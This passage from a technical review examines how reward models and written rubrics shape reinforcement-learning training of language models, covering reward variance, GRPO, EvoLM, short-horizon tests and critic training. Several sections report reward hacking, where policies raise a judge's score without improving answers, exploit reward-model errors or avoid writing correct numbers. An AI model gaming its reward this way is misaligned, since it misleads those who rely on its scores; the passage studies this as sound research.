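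Potential-based shaping is of little use for tuning a judge. The judge scores a finished answer, so an attempt is a single move from the prompt to the answer, and the bonus reduces to −Φ(prompt). Every answer in the group gets the same bonus, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. Even in tasks with many steps, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) showed in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that this kind of shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates noisier. A rubric edit that changes what GRPO learns therefore can't be potential-based shaping alone, and we need some other argument that it is safe.

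A looser condition applies to single answers. If the edited rubric still gives its highest score to the same answer, a perfectly trained policy would still write that answer. But even two judges that rank all possible answers identically, and so have the same best policy, could differ greatly in how fast a policy learns from them.

### How a perfect ranking can train slowly

Take one prompt with two possible answers. The policy writes the better one with probability p. Inside the policy, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities. If the judge's scores for the answers differ by Δ, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the better answer's logit is

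p(1 − p) × Δ

At p = 0.5, a judge with a gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25, and a judge with a gap of 0.1 gives 0.025. Both judges rank the answers perfectly, but with a fixed step size and no rescaling of the scores, the policy needs ten times as long to make the same progress under the second judge. A judge that ranked the answers the wrong way round with a gap of 1 would give −0.25, so the policy would learn the wrong answer as quickly as it learns the right one under the first judge. The gradient also shrinks when the better answer is rare. At p = 0.01, even a gap of 1 gives only about 0.01.

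Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved general versions of this result. They study *reward models*, which are networks trained on comparisons between answers to output a single score, without a written rubric. They compare accuracy, defined in the same way as judge accuracy, with *reward variance*:

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²], with answers y drawn from the current policy

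The variance of a judge's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy writes. In the example, it is p(1 − p)Δ², or 0.25 for the first judge and 0.0025 for the second. Accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, while variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

Their first theorem sets a minimum training time. Let t be the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. The reward in question can be the training reward, the true reward or any other. Then

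t ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the training reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen amount, the model, the maximum answer length and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If V falls by a factor of 1,000 and C stays the same, the minimum time rises tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy can't move far in a short time.

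The next theorem shows that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which t is arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/n under which t is at most on the order of 1/π(y), where n is the number of possible answers and π(y) is the initial probability of some good answer y. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest and can get every comparison among the others wrong. With 100 possible answers, it might rank only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 percent.

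Razin and colleagues also prove that which reward model is better depends on the policy being trained. Suppose reward model A gives a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else, while reward model B does this for a different good answer. A policy that sometimes writes A's answer but almost never B's will learn quickly from A and arbitrarily slowly from B. B is the better choice for a policy that sometimes writes B's answer but almost never A's, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

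These results show what can happen but don't establish how often it does. The two comparisons assume a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible answer, and all three theorems assume exact gradients. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly.

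### What GRPO's rescaling repairs

GRPO removes the tenfold difference in the two-answer example. In a group with one answer of each kind, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap between their scores is 1 or 0.1. So under GRPO, a judge isn't worse for training just because it uses a narrow range of scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when the scores tie. A judge that gives whole-number ratings may give two answers a 7 because the difference in quality is too small for its scale. Ties also arise when the policy rarely writes a good answer. If each answer has probability p = 0.01 of being good, 92 percent of groups of eight contain only equally bad answers, which no judge can separate.

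Noise in the judge's scores is a further problem. Suppose each score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true gap between two answers is 1, the errors almost never reverse their order. If the gap is 0.1, they reverse it in about 24 percent of pairs, and GRPO applies those mistaken updates at full strength, so the average push toward the better answer falls to about half. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't help, because it would multiply the errors too. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up rewards amplifies noise in the gradient, and in their preliminary experiments scaling didn't change the pattern of results. Under GRPO, then, the gaps between a judge's scores need to be large compared with its errors, and the raw spread of the scores doesn't show whether they are.

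### Tests with reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training policies with finished reward models. They did not tune the reward models based on how well the policies performed, so the experiments are evidence about which properties of a judge predict training success. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences and treated its scores as the true reward.

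Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in how many of the training prompts had answers from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of answers but compressed the gaps between them. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained policies with each reward model and with ArmoRM itself. The table leaves out two intermediate mixtures.

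| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

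The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but with compressed gaps between their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations don't establish that accuracy does harm, because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

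Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given level of true reward after changing less. So the length of the training run affects which reward model looks best, and an outer loop that stops each run early will favour reward models that raise the true reward quickly.

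These policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so the effect of variance could well be smaller in a GRPO run than in this experiment.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark, had the highest variance for every policy. Its scores rose more during training than those of any other reward model, but the true reward didn't rise to match. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO in this setting and concluded that the theory's implications hold for it too.

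High accuracy is a better guide when the judge only has to choose between answers. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N answers and the judge picks one, so only the ranking matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting. But a reward model that picks answers well can still train a policy badly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares three reward models that did about equally well at best-of-N. Policies trained with two of the three quickly began to give worse answers. The cause was not slow learning but reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward model's score without improving its answers.

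### The reward model behind the weakest policy

Among systems with written rubrics, *EvoLM* offers the most striking case. It rewards its rubric writer for helping a judge tell answers apart. To see what rubrics add, *EvoLM* also trained a policy on scores from Skywork-RM-V2, a leading reward model that uses no rubric. Every policy started from Qwen3-8B and received 500 updates. In the rubric conditions shown here, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge applied the criteria. RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can pick the better answer, and the last column averages the trained policy's scores on twelve tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge and writing.

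| Source of the training reward | RewardBench 2 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics written by Qwen3-8B without extra training | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained beforehand, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer trained alongside the policy | 46.0% | 69.3% |

Training with the most accurate scorer produced the weakest policy by a wide margin. *EvoLM* attributes this to over-optimization, in which a policy keeps raising an imperfect reward after its answers have stopped improving. The paper argues that, unlike fixed criteria, a rubric writer that keeps learning can adapt as the policy changes.

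The other rows of the table support only part of that explanation. The policy trained with a frozen rubric writer scored only one point lower than the policy trained with a writer that kept learning, and even rubrics from an untrained writer produced a policy within two points. Adaptation can therefore account for only a small part of the 9.6-point gap. Unlike the rubric systems, the Skywork model had learned its preferences from a large collection of comparisons and received no criteria for the particular question. It also outputs a continuous number, so two answers almost never tie, and GRPO trains on the difference even when it is only noise. The rubric judge gives tied scores more often, and *EvoLM*'s training discards tied groups and samples new ones. That could explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of over-optimization.

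The gap also varies by test. The policies scored within half a point of each other on both mathematics tests and on instruction following. More than half of the total difference came from one coding test, where the Skywork policy scored 47.9 percent and the *EvoLM* policy 86.2, and one set of logic puzzles, where they scored 56.4 and 82.3. Scores on the coding test also varied widely across the rubric conditions, and the policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics scored only 58.7. The main comparison doesn't list the policy's scores before training, so we can't tell from it whether the Skywork model made the policy worse or improved it less.

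The results also don't suggest that accuracy is harmful in general. *EvoLM* varied the size of the judge as well. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge can pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The smallest judge scored 22.1 percent and trained a policy that averaged 67.9, while the largest listed judge scored 67.6 percent and trained one that averaged 69.0. If a judge at chance level trains a policy nearly as well as a much more accurate judge does, the policy tests are probably a poor measure of judge quality. *EvoLM* reports that the highest RewardBench 2 score never produced the best policy in these side comparisons, but most of the differences were only a point or two, and in one comparison the more accurate variant tied for first.

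Benchmarks may measure the wrong kind of accuracy, because they score a judge on answers that the policy being trained didn't write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares how well different accuracy measures predict which reward model will train the better policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted this far worse than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. Reward models with higher benchmark scores even tended to train worse policies. Similarly, Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained policies badly.

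### Teaching and measuring

One response to this evidence is to treat a judge's instructions purely as a means of training the policy. Thirst isn't part of fitness, but removing the penalty for it would leave the agent worse fed. By the same reasoning, a rubric should include a criterion if policies trained with it perform better, and the criterion's agreement with expert labels is at most a clue that they will. This position is strengthened by the fact that the best judge depends on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of judges could identify the best one for every model.

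However, the argument relies on a fixed measure of success that is separate from the reward, which rubric developers often lack. Singh and colleagues could use a misleading reward safely because fitness stayed fixed and a program could count it. DERL has a similar safeguard because it can count completed tasks and correct answers. For medical advice, the physicians' criteria may be the closest available thing to a written definition of a good answer. If a system rewrites those criteria to help the policy learn, and then uses the rewritten rubric to decide whether the policy has improved, it no longer has a fixed measure to check that decision against.

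The other position is that a rubric has uses beyond training. Developers report rubric scores as evidence of quality, and people can read the criteria to learn what a model was trained to do. *EvoLM* lists this readability as one advantage of rubrics over reward models. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats interpretability as a goal of its own, alongside preserving the best policy and speeding up learning. A reward tuned only for teaching can fail to explain what its designers want. The best reward in the food-and-water experiment gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, so anyone who read it as a statement of purpose would conclude that the designers wanted a thirsty agent.

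Tuning also makes scores harder to compare. If a system replaces each criterion once the policy has mastered it, the policy can improve for weeks while its score stays the same. If developers tune a separate rubric for each model, the models' scores no longer share a scale. Tuning may make the rubric worse for training too, because edits that speed up the first few hundred updates can introduce errors that the policy exploits later, as happened with the learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' longer runs.

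The two positions conflict mainly when a single rubric is used for both training and measurement. A developer can instead keep one version fixed for measurement and tune a copy for training. Gupta and colleagues do this with numerical rewards. Their outer loop adjusts how much weight to give a designer's hints, but it evaluates each trained policy by the original reward, so it can reduce the weight of a misleading hint to zero. Devidze describes how to design rewards that speed up learning and still preserve the best policy, but this requires a teacher who already knows the best policy, and nobody does for open-ended questions. Keeping two rubrics also requires a judge that can reliably apply the fixed one to answers its writers never saw.

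Changing the training prompts provides some of the benefit without editing the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* describes methods that skip prompts the policy almost always passes or fails, or that choose prompts more often when their scores vary. Researchers developed these methods for tasks with right and wrong answers, and the paper extends the idea to rubric scores. The policy gets more to learn from, and a score on any given prompt still means the same thing.

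The case for choosing a judge by how well it teaches is weakest when the outer loop measures the trained policy only by the judge's own scores. An outer loop that selected for reward variance would have picked RM-Gemma-2B every time from the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested.

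## What shorter tests reward

Searches like DERL's need dozens of full training runs, so developers often use shorter tests. Some train each candidate for a few hundred steps. Others calculate the effect of a single training update, or skip training and ask the model to revise one answer. Most of the evidence on these tests comes from reward programs, training weights and written critiques, so it applies to a judge's rubric only by analogy.

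### A criterion that leads early and falls behind

Suppose a policy answers 2 percent of a set of hard questions correctly, and GRPO samples eight answers to each question. The probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers, so that a correctness reward doesn't tie, is

1 − 0.98⁸ − 0.02⁸ ≈ 0.15

Suppose half of the answers show their working. A criterion that rewards working then gives different scores to answers in the same group in 1 − 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 99 percent, of groups of eight. Suppose also that answers with working are right 3 percent of the time and answers without it 1 percent. Rewarding working then also raises accuracy, but never above 3 percent, because once every answer shows working, the criterion scores them all the same.

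A small calculation shows when the two rewards swap ranks. In it, the policy has one logit for showing working and one for being right, and each reward moves only its own logit. If a fraction f of a group earns the reward, GRPO pushes the logit by √(f(1 − f)), which is zero when all answers in the group score the same and 0.5 when half of them earn the reward. Averaged over all possible groups, the push starts at 0.46 for working and 0.05 for correctness. With a step size of 0.01, accuracy changes as follows.

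| Updates | Rewarding working | Rewarding correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 3.0% | 18% |

On the first update, the working criterion raises accuracy more than twice as fast as the correctness reward, and it stays ahead for about 570 updates. Progress under the correctness reward speeds up during training because more correct answers mean fewer tied groups. At 18 percent accuracy, 80 percent of groups are not tied.

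The exact crossing point means little, since doubling the step size would halve it. A real policy may also never produce a right answer to some questions, and then rewarding correctness can't improve its answers to them. But if the two rewards do cross, any test that stops before then will favor the working criterion, however precisely it measures accuracy.

### Five hundred training steps

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes a search whose winning reward looks much like the working criterion. A language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten small reward programs in each of five rounds, and after the first round it could read a ranked list of the earlier ones. Each program's score was added to three fixed rewards, two for using the required tags and one for the right answer. Ahmadi and colleagues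 trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K for 500 GRPO steps with each of the 50 programs. The whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

They ranked the candidates by F1, which usually balances two kinds of error. But they define F1 as 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, so the order is the same as ranking by accuracy. They measured F1 on GSM8K's test questions, which probably overstates the winners' performance somewhat.

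The top program gives 3 points for three or more non-empty lines of working, 2 for two and 1 for one, and does not check the answer. The policy trained with it reached 64.9 percent accuracy, compared with 43.8 percent for the three fixed rewards alone. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the scoring marked a right answer wrong if its tags were faulty. Another policy's accuracy in the study rose by 9.2 points when the scoring ignored the tags.

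By the end of its 500 training steps, about nine in ten of this policy's test answers had at least three lines of working, enough for full marks from the line counter. Further training would have had to rely mostly on the other rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the policy was padding its answers and found that correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5 on average) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic. This makes the crudest kind of padding unlikely, but it doesn't show whether line counting would stay harmless in a run several times as long.

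Short runs are good at finding rewards that quickly make the policy worse. One candidate gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of working. The policy learned to write almost no working and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 3 percent. Another candidate took away a point whenever the correct number appeared in the working, so the policy learned to avoid writing that number, and its accuracy was 5.5 percent. When Ahmadi and colleagues combined five randomly chosen candidates, including the bonus for short working, accuracy was 2.4 percent.

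However, the brevity bonus may have failed because it was applied too early. Ahmadi and colleagues say that it dominated training before the policy had learned to solve the problems. A policy that already solved most of them might have learned to be concise. A test that always starts from the same untrained policy can't reveal rewards that become useful later in training.

Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that 500 steps can't identify rewards whose effects appear only after much longer training, and they leave a 2,000-step retest of the best candidates to future work. Their results suggest that longer training would have raised scores further. A combination of five rewards reached 59.1 percent after 300 steps, while other combinations of five reached 64 to 66 percent after 500.

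They also trained their final policies for only 500 steps, the same length as the test runs. For training of that length, the search tuned rewards by downstream success in the strict sense. The test becomes a stand-in for downstream success only if a developer uses the winning reward in a longer run.

### One training update

A developer can also calculate how a slight change to the reward during a single update would change the policy. Differentiation gives this for every parameter of the reward at once, and the result is called a *meta-gradient*. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) derived it for policies trained by reinforcement learning, building on the optimal reward problem.

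Suppose the policy writes an answer y and receives the reward r(y), which depends on the numbers φ. With step size α, a basic update changes the policy's parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ + α r(y) ∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the current policy. Since φ enters only through r(y), changing φ changes the updated parameters by

dθ′/dφ = α (dr(y)/dφ) ∇log π(y)

The chain rule then multiplies this by the effect of the parameters on the outer score:

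dPerf(θ′)/dφ = α (dr(y)/dφ) × [∇Perf(θ′) · ∇log π(y)]

The term in square brackets is positive if making y more likely also improves the policy, and the outer loop then changes φ to reward y more. If the term is negative, the outer loop changes φ to reward y less. DERL needed a group of finished policies to estimate which way to move, whereas this calculation needs one update and a measurement of the result.

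In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, φ stood for the parameters of a neural network whose output they added to a video game's score. The policy learned from the sum, while the outer loop adjusted φ to raise only the game score. They reused each round of play for both halves of the calculation, correcting for the fact that it came from the older policy. The learned rewards improved performance on most, but not all, of the games and simulated robot tasks tested.

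The same calculation could tune the weights in a rubric. If r(y) is a weighted sum of criteria, its derivative with respect to one weight is 1 when the answer meets that criterion and 0 when it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a weight receives no gradient from a group in which every answer meets the criterion or none does. In the worked example, 85 percent of groups provide no gradient for the correctness weight, and 1 percent provide none for the working weight. The calculation can't tune the wording of a criterion, because r(y) has no derivative with respect to a sentence.

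*MetaOPD* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the calculation for *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores how plausible each token (a word or piece of a word) is. The system trains a small network to set how much each token counts. Before every real update, it calculates a trial update and measures how much probability the updated student gives to reference solutions. It then works backward through the trial update to adjust the network, discards the trial student, and updates the real one with the new token weights.

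This method tunes token weights instead of a rubric, and it uses no judge. The outer score also measures the likelihood of solutions from the training set, whereas the developers want accuracy on new problems. The method still helped. After 696 updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 27.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.1 percent when every token counted equally. A smaller student improved from 16.0 to 18.0 percent. Training directly on the reference solutions as well as on the teacher's feedback lowered average accuracy, so the gain probably doesn't come just from access to those solutions.

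Looking one update ahead can help over a full run, at least in the single training seed that Wang and colleagues used. They caution that their gradient describes a local effect and doesn't guarantee long-term improvement. Their design also limits the harm from a short-sighted choice, because every token keeps a weight between 0.6 and 1.67. A reward search that can drop a criterion doesn't have this limit.

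*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the effect of several updates without differentiating through any of them. One copy of a model trains on a weighted mixture of real and artificial conversations. A second copy starts from the first and trains on the same mixture plus a set of real validation tasks. A conversation gains weight if the second copy fits it better than the first does, which suggests that the conversation teaches something the validation tasks also require. Like MetaOPD, the method changes how much each piece of training data counts but does not change the judging.

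### When near-term progress misleads

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used the name *short-horizon bias* for the general problem that settings tuned for progress over the next few steps can be much worse in the long run. They studied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network.

The network's error is like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. Each update relies on a small, noisy sample of data, so the network bounces between the sides as it moves along the floor. Lowering the learning rate stops the bouncing, and the error falls at once, but the network then barely moves along the floor. A test that lasts a few steps measures only the immediate fall.

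Wu and colleagues measured the effect in an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, a schedule that minimized the error of each next step had an expected error of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the error at step 250. They then trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. At step 20,000, its training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned over 100 steps than with one tuned over all 20,000. The gap in classification errors was much smaller.

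The bias arose in the artificial problem only when there was both noise and a valley much steeper in some directions than in others. If either was missing, looking one step ahead was the best policy.

Part of this carries over to rewards almost directly. In a basic update, doubling every reward doubles the size of the step, so the scale of the reward acts as a learning rate. An outer loop that tunes rewards over a few updates could shrink them for the same reason that Wu and colleagues' schedules shrank the learning rate. GRPO prevents this by dividing out the scale within each group.

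The result is only an analogy, and its figures don't show how large the bias is for rewards. But short tests can also be biased for reasons specific to rewards. The worked example uses average updates and has no valley, yet the short test still picks the reward that eventually loses, because one criterion is easy to satisfy and soon yields no further gains, while the other rarely gives a signal at first. Razin and colleagues saw a related pattern in actual policies, where the accuracy of a reward model mattered more as training went on.

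Making the test slightly longer may not help much. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) examines using short runs to choose how gradually to raise the learning rate at the start of a 128,000-update run. Extending the short runs from 20,000 to 64,000 updates didn't steadily improve the choice, and most of the change came while the runs were still short.

*Planning to Learn* (2026) suggests that the right horizon depends on how much training remains. The paper tests a training objective that looks ahead by a chosen amount, the horizon. On an image classifier, fixed horizons of three or less did substantially worse than the ordinary objective, and horizons of ten or more only matched it. A horizon that started long and shrank as the training budget ran out did better than the ordinary objective and these fixed horizons. If rewards behave similarly, a 500-step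 test is riskiest at the start of a long run and more reasonable near the end, when little training is left to mispredict.

### One revision

The shortest test is a single revision, which needs no training. Ding and colleagues include such a test in the reward for their rubric writer. It favours a different kind of criterion from a one-update test. Suppose a medical policy never asks where the patient lives. All responses in each group then tie on a criterion that requires this question, so the policy learns nothing about it from a single GRPO update. But a policy that reads the criterion can add the question immediately. By contrast, telling a policy that its answer to a hard mathematics problem must be correct will seldom make the revised answer correct.

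The most detailed comparison of rewards for useful revisions concerns *critics*, models that write advice on an answer instead of scoring it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for creative writing and research reports. The policy wrote an answer, the critic wrote four critiques of it, and the policy revised the answer once under each. GRPO then trained the critic on one of three rewards, all of which came from a larger language model:

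- **Quality:** the larger model rates the critique without seeing the revision.
- **Improvement:** it compares the revised answer with the original.
- **Both:** it reads everything and asks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

Kim and colleagues first measured how much one revision raised the score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark. They then trained the policy to prefer successful revisions over its original answers and tested it without a critic. The last column covers open-ended creative text from a second benchmark, HelloBench. The untrained critic is a much larger model that was only asked for feedback.

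| Critic | Gain from one revision | Trained policy, WritingBench | Trained policy, HelloBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, policy before training | – | 72.3 | 39.1 |
| Untrained large critic | +1.49 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| Rewarded for quality | +1.90 | 75.2 | 49.8 |
| Rewarded for improvement | +2.11 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| Rewarded for both | +2.78 | 76.0 | 53.8 |

The revision test predicted the trained policies' results fairly well on the same benchmark. The top two critics ranked the same after training, although the differences between critics were smaller and the other two changed places. On HelloBench, the critic rewarded for improvement produced the weakest trained policy of the four, despite having the second-best revision gain on WritingBench. Repeated HelloBench evaluations varied by several points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The combined reward did best on all six measures, and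 rewarding improvement alone had no consistent advantage over rewarding quality alone.

One reason is that an answer can improve without help from the critique. When Kim and colleagues asked the policy to revise with no critique, its score still rose by 0.97. It rose by only 0.55 when the policy was given a critique written for a different answer. Nearly half of the gain under the improvement-rewarded critic might therefore have happened without a critique.

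GRPO deals with part of this problem. All four critiques in a group concern the same answer, so a gain that every revision shares cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Random variation between revisions doesn't cancel, so a useless critique that happens to precede a good revision still earns credit. Averaging over several revisions per critique reduces this noise. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critics only through preferences between revised answers. It samples five revisions for each critique and acknowledges that this may be too few.

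The revision test also depends heavily on which model does the revising. Larger critics wrote critiques that scored higher for quality, but these hardly improved the revisions when the policy stayed the same. Larger policies improved their answers more when given the same critique. Kim and colleagues also trained critics for three policies and used each critic's advice to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for critics trained for smaller models.

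A reward for successful revisions can also make a critic worse at judging. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested three rewards based on the results of revision and found that critics did not learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones reliably with any of them. Training improved their judgment of one kind of answer but weakened it for the other, leaving some critics too ready to find fault and others too reluctant. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the final answer, because a critic that objects to everything will prompt the policy to fix many wrong answers and is not penalized when the policy ignores a mistaken objection to a right one.

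*Critique-RL* addresses this problem by training the critic's judgment first, then training it to be helpful while preserving that judgment. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards accurate verdicts and effective revisions together. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains critics for sarcasm detection, gives separate rewards for an accurate score and for feedback that leads a frozen model to make a visible correction. All three check the critic's judgment against known correct answers. Creative writing has no such answers, so Kim and colleagues had to rely on the larger model's opinion, which they compared with a second model's rankings and with human preferences on 50 prompts.

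## Rubrics rewarded for telling answers apart

A revision test takes extra compute because the policy has to write new answers for every candidate rubric. A less demanding test reuses answers the policy has already written. The judge scores them under the candidate rubric, and the rubric gets a higher reward if the scores clearly differ. This *discriminative reward* is the most common stand-in for training success among systems that tune written rubrics.

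Rewarding rubrics for telling answers apart is useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group of tied scores. But a difference in scores only helps if the better answer gets the higher one. Shan and Shao include this requirement in their definition of discriminative power, which a rubric has if it gives clearly different scores to good and bad answers. Accuracy on held-out preference data can measure it. Most of the systems below have no preference labels during training, so they either assume which answer is better or reward the spread of scores regardless of which answer scores higher. None of the systems chooses rubrics by how well the trained policy later scores, so the policy results they report only check rubrics that have already been chosen.

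### EvoLM's two phases

*EvoLM* trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions (as the policy) and to write rubrics, with a different prompt for each role. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps, starting with the policy. In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers per question, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 under the rubric, and GRPO updates the model. In the rubric phase, the system takes two of the policy's answers to a question and treats one as better. The model writes eight rubrics for the question without seeing either answer, the judge scores both answers under each rubric, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics that earn the highest reward.

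The judge is the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and its parameters never change. Each rubric earns

reward = 0.7 × (score of preferred answer − score of other answer) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the rubric follows the required structure and 0 if it doesn't. If a valid rubric gives the preferred answer 0.9 and the other 0.5, it earns 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. A valid rubric that scores them equally earns 0.30, and one that swaps the two scores earns 0.02.

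The formula simplifies a probabilistic version, in which the probability that the judge agrees with the preference is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the *margin*, the difference between the two scores. The rubric's reward in that version is the logarithm of this probability, so a small increase in the margin raises the reward about half as much near m = 1 as near m = 0. In the simplified version, a given increase in the margin always raises the reward by the same amount, whether it helps correct a wrong ranking or exaggerates a correct one.

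Rewarding rubrics by their margin can favor a less accurate style even if every preference is right. Suppose one style of rubric ranks two pairs correctly, by 0.1 each, while another ranks the first pair correctly by 0.9 and the second wrongly by 0.3. The second style has three times the average margin but half the accuracy. If each group contained equal numbers of both styles, GRPO's rescaling within each question would make them tie, despite the difference in accuracy.

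### What makes the later answer "better"

*EvoLM* has three ways of making preference pairs without human labels:

- *Temporal contrast* pairs a current answer with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treats the current one as better.
- *Inferred question* has the policy guess which question its answer was responding to. The policy then answers the guessed question, and the system treats that second answer as worse.
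- *Rubric-conditioned* pairing compares an answer written with a rubric in the prompt to one written without it, and treats the first as better.

The paper describes all three as active by default, but its main run used temporal contrast alone.

The inferred-question method makes a fairly safe assumption, because a guessed question usually loses some details of the real one. The rubric-conditioned method favours criteria that the policy can follow on request, whether or not following them improves the answer. Temporal contrast assumes that the policy improves as it trains, but the policy is trained to score well under previous rubrics. If those rubrics rewarded the wrong things, the later answer may be worse than the earlier one.

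Take a criterion that the judge marks as 1 or 0. If a share *a* of the earlier answers meet it and a share *b* of the current ones do, its expected margin is

b − a

Temporal contrast rewards a criterion according to how much more often the policy meets it now than before. Suppose the share of correct answers has risen from 60 to 65 percent, and the share with headings from 40 to 70 percent. A correctness criterion gets a reward of 0.05 and a headings criterion gets 0.30. If the share of correct answers had instead fallen from 65 to 60 percent, the correctness criterion would get −0.05, and the rubric writer would learn to leave it out. The next policy phase would then train on the headings criterion, making headings even more common.

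Two things limit this loop. Once nearly every answer has headings, *a* and *b* are both close to 1 and the criterion stops earning reward. The first policy phase also uses rubrics from the untrained model, so the early trends reflect a general-purpose model's idea of a good answer, which is often sensible. But the writer never sees the answers, so it can't respond to the merits of a particular pair. It can only learn what tends to distinguish newer answers from older ones.

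*EvoLM* doesn't report how often the later answer was actually better. In Chen and colleagues' run of the same fixed schedule, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 60.8 percent at step 500 and 61.0 percent at step 1,000. This suggests that training seldom made two answers from that period differ in correctness, yet temporal contrast always labels the newer one better. Answers to the conversational and writing prompts in the training data may have improved more than accuracy on these benchmarks did.

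*EvoLM*'s ablations also give some evidence about how much the reliability of the labels matters. If it mattered a great deal, pairs of answers taken from points further apart in training should produce more accurate rubrics, since the policy has had longer to improve between them.

| Source of the pairs | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal contrast, 5–20 steps apart | 48.8% | 68.6% |
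| Temporal contrast, 20–100 steps apart (main run) | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Temporal contrast, 100–300 steps apart | 47.1% | 68.9% |
| Inferred question | 48.1% | 68.6% |
| Rubric-conditioned | 48.4% | 68.6% |
| All three methods | 49.3% | 67.8% |

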